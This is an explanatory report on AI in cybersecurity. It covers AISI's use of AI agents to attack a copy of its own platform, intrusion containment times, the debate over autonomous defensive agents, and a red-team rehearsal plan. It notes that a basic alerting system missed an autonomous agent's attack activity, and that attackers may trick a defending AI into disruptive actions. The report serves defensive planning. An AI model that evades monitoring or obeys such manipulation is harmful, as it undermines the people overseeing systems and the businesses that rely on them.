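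Staff often forget the agents they use themselves. A programmer's coding agent may hold keys to the live booking system, which makes it a more valuable target than the public chatbot. It belongs on the same list as the chatbot, with an owner and a tested shutdown procedure.

### Searching one's own systems with AI

Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of AISI's own research platform. Staff used a staging copy, which had the same defences as the live platform but no real data or users. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or steal login details.

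Asking a coding agent to review the source code was the easiest method to set up. It produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Some described trade-offs that AISI had made on purpose, and in others the agent had overlooked protections elsewhere in the code. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the important reports from the rest, so this method used the most staff time.

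AISI also let models attack the running copy, sometimes on their own and sometimes with a security researcher who approved each action and followed promising leads by hand. Both approaches revealed a serious weakness that let an ordinary user access other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

One model found this route for less than £150, and the models cost under £1,000 for the whole project. If an engineer's time costs £80 an hour, £1,000 buys about 12 hours. AISI doesn't give a total for staff time, but people from its engineering, security and cyber teams worked on the search, so their time almost certainly cost far more than the models. A company should therefore reserve engineers' time for checking and repairs before it starts searching. Further searching adds little if serious findings arrive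 faster than staff can fix them.

During the search, AISI's basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain login details. Anyone repeating the exercise should leave their usual monitoring on and record what it detects.

A company could roughly estimate how many weaknesses the models missed by planting ten harmless mistakes in the copy beforehand. If the models find only six, they have probably missed a sizeable share of the real ones too. This works only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to find as real ones, so someone experienced in attacking systems should design them.

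The travel company would do best to start with a running copy of its booking system and one question, such as whether a hotel's account can reach customers' records. The model will be attacking the copy, so the precautions for hacking tests also apply.

### Containing an intruder within minutes

In 2025, criminals who broke into a network took an average of 29 minutes to reach another machine or a more powerful account, according to figures from the security firm CrowdStrike that MalwareTech cites. The fastest took 27 seconds. If these times vary in the same way as in the patching model, a company that needs 30 minutes to contain an intruder would be quick enough in only 36% of attacks. Cutting that time to five minutes would raise the share to 84%, and cutting it to one minute would raise it to 97%. The attacker's time is measured from the break-in, so any delay in detecting it lowers all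 these percentages.

Containment time includes every step from the first alert to isolating the machine. In many companies, analysts can raise an alarm within seconds but need another department's permission to disconnect anything. Faster analysis doesn't help if permission takes half an hour.

MalwareTech recommends that security software automatically disconnect a laptop from the network and lock the user's account as soon as it detects an attempt to steal passwords from the laptop's memory. Nearly all such software already offers this feature, which needs no AI, and ordinary work rarely triggers these alerts. Even if the rule wrongly disconnected three employees a month for an hour each, the company would lose only 36 working hours a year. Staff also need to replace any passwords and keys the laptop held, because an intruder who copied them can come back after the company has wiped the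 machine.

### The dispute over automated defence

The NCSC eventually wants AI agents to do much more than isolate laptops. In Cyber Shield, a project it is developing with Britain's science and technology department, "red" agents would look for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would contain intruders and repair flaws, sometimes without waiting for a person. Futurescot reports that organisations would control their own agents, which would share what they learn and work together on national operations, such as quickly blocking malicious websites.

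David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why defending with autonomous tools is difficult in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). Martin (2026) summarises the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Autonomous tools are good at tasks with a clear signal of success. Attackers get such a signal, for example a working exploit, but defenders often can't tell whether an action has worked. A failed attempt usually does an attacker little harm, whereas defenders act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can stop the business just as an intruder could.

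If an AI agent makes the right choice 95% of the time, an attacker can retry the 5% of actions that fail. At that rate, a defender whose agent makes 100 changes a month gets about five wrong, and any one of them might take bookings offline. Chismon concludes that a person still has to weigh such actions and answer for them, and that organisations can't wait for automated defence to protect them.

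Others worry more about delay. The Five Eyes agencies say defenders must use AI because their adversaries already do. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ tells Computer Weekly that teams can't wait for AI-driven attacks to mature before adapting, though he agrees that they should fix basic weaknesses first. In the same article, Michael Adjej of Illumio, another security company, doubts that organisations with old systems and slow patching could defend themselves at machine speed, even with Cyber Shield.

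MalwareTech rejects fighting AI with AI altogether, because a defending agent has to handle far more information than an attacking one and avoid disrupting the business. Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. MalwareTech wrote in September that AI-automated attacks were extremely rare, but two months later the NCSC reported a marked rise. The essay also estimated that each successful attack by Mythos Preview on AISI's earlier range cost $8,000 to $42,000, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the harder Zero Energy range was $168. The essay's advice to harden systems first remains sound, because hardening works against fast attackers whether or not they use AI.

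The two sides' slogans overstate their disagreement. Hardly anyone objects to software that isolates a laptop, and Chismon encourages low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat reports for analysts. The open question is when to let an AI agent change important systems. The NCSC suggests judging each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. For the travel company, this might lead to the following decisions.

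| Action | Likely result of a mistake | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise threat reports | An analyst misses something | Let AI do it |
| Isolate one laptop after a password-theft alert | An employee loses an hour | Use a fixed rule |
| Cancel one leaked key | One service stops until staff replace the key | Use a fixed rule for minor services, and ask a person about payments |
| Change the main firewall | Bookings stop for everyone | Let AI suggest the change and a person approve it |

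The company can move an action to the automatic group after a trial in which AI makes recommendations and a person decides. If 300 recommendations in a row would have caused no harm, the rate of harmful ones is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule. That might be good enough for isolating laptops, but it is much too weak for the main firewall, where one mistake could cost a day's sales. The trial also provides little evidence of how the AI would respond to an attacker who tries to trick it into shutting something down.

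### A rehearsal for a mid-sized firm

Suppose the travel company has 400 employees, a security team of three and an outside firm that watches its alerts at night. It hires a red team for a four-week rehearsal that starts as if an attacker had already broken in. MalwareTech recommends this kind of exercise because criminals must take many more steps after the first break-in to get most of what they want.

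The red team makes ten attempts, some starting from an employee's laptop and the others from a hotel's account on the price-update page. In each attempt, the team tries to copy a file of 1,000 invented customer records and take control of the backups. Five attempts run at full speed with AI agents, including two at night or on a weekend. The other five are limited to a few actions a day, because the noisy attacks in the public record may not be typical.

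The testers may use an agentic offensive framework that they have inspected, along with ordinary administration tools and publicly known flaws. They may not use zero-days, delete or encrypt anything, open real customer records, or touch systems that belong to hotels or payment companies. The agents can reach only an agreed list of addresses. These limits also keep the test realistic. MalwareTech warns that red teams sometimes try to win by any means, which prepares a company for attacks it is unlikely to face.

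Security monitoring staff know that a red-team exercise will take place during the quarter, but not on which dates. Two managers know the dates, and either can stop the exercise. When staff raise an alarm, one of these managers checks whether the red team caused it, so that nobody dismisses a real attack as part of the exercise.

| Measurement | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Alert before the testers reach a second machine or account | At least four of the five fast attempts |
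| Time from alert to isolated machine and locked account | Five minutes or less in every fast attempt that raises an alert |
| Slow attempts that staff notice before the testers copy the file | At least three of five |
| Attempts stopped by a block or a fixed rule, with no human decision | At least five of ten |
| Replacement of every password and key on the testers' list | Within four hours of the alert |
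| Control of the backups | The testers never get it |
| Booking system restored on clean machines | Within 24 hours, with no more than an hour of bookings lost |

These pass marks are a starting point, and the company should adjust them to its own losses. A travel firm that loses $200,000 on a day without bookings might want to recover in eight hours. Even if staff stop all five fast attempts, the company can be 95% confident only that they would stop at least 55% of similar ones (0.05<sup>1/5</sup>).

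Managers need practice too. During one night-time attempt, the coordinator phones the manager on call, describes what the analysts can see, and asks whether to take the booking system offline. To pass, the manager must decide within ten minutes without looking for someone more senior. On another day, staff take bookings by phone for four hours, and the finance team shows that it could pay everyone without the personnel system, which is worth testing given the European Commission's payroll disruption in November.

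After the rehearsal, the company should fix the defences that failed and, within a month, retest them with the same attacks from a different starting point. It should repeat the whole exercise at least once a year with the newest models the testers can get, because passing a test against last year's agents is weak evidence that the company can withstand this year's.

### A channel for outsiders

The Five Eyes list doesn't include a way for outsiders to report flaws, though setting one up costs little. The travel company needs only a monitored address, a safe harbour and a published scope that includes a request for reproducible reports.

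This step comes last because outsiders would otherwise spend time reporting forgotten pages and missing patches that the company could find itself. But the company can publish the contact address on the first day, so that a stranger who finds a leaked key knows where to report it.

### What a small firm can skip

A travel agency with ten employees can skip the red team, the AI search of its systems, round-the-clock analysts and any product marketed as AI defence. It probably rents its email and booking software, so the providers do most of the patching. It should choose providers that say how quickly they fix serious flaws.

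*How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, from the NI Cyber Security Centre, lists five steps that follow the Five Eyes list and are still a good guide for an organisation of this size. The agency should turn on automatic updates, replace devices that no longer get them, and close any remote access to office computers. It should use passkeys for email, banking and bookings, starting with email, because an intruder who controls the owner's inbox can often reset every other password. British firms can use Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, as a checklist.

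A small business can rehearse for an attack in an afternoon. The owner sets aside the usual laptop and phone, then tries to restore yesterday's bookings on another machine and call the bank and the software provider using numbers kept on paper. At least one backup should be out of reach of anyone who has the owner's password.

Headcount is a poor guide to how much security some small firms need. An attacker who breaches an eight-person company that runs booking software for 200 hotels could gain access to all of the hotels. The company needs most of what the mid-sized firm needs, and it should ask its customers to help pay for it.
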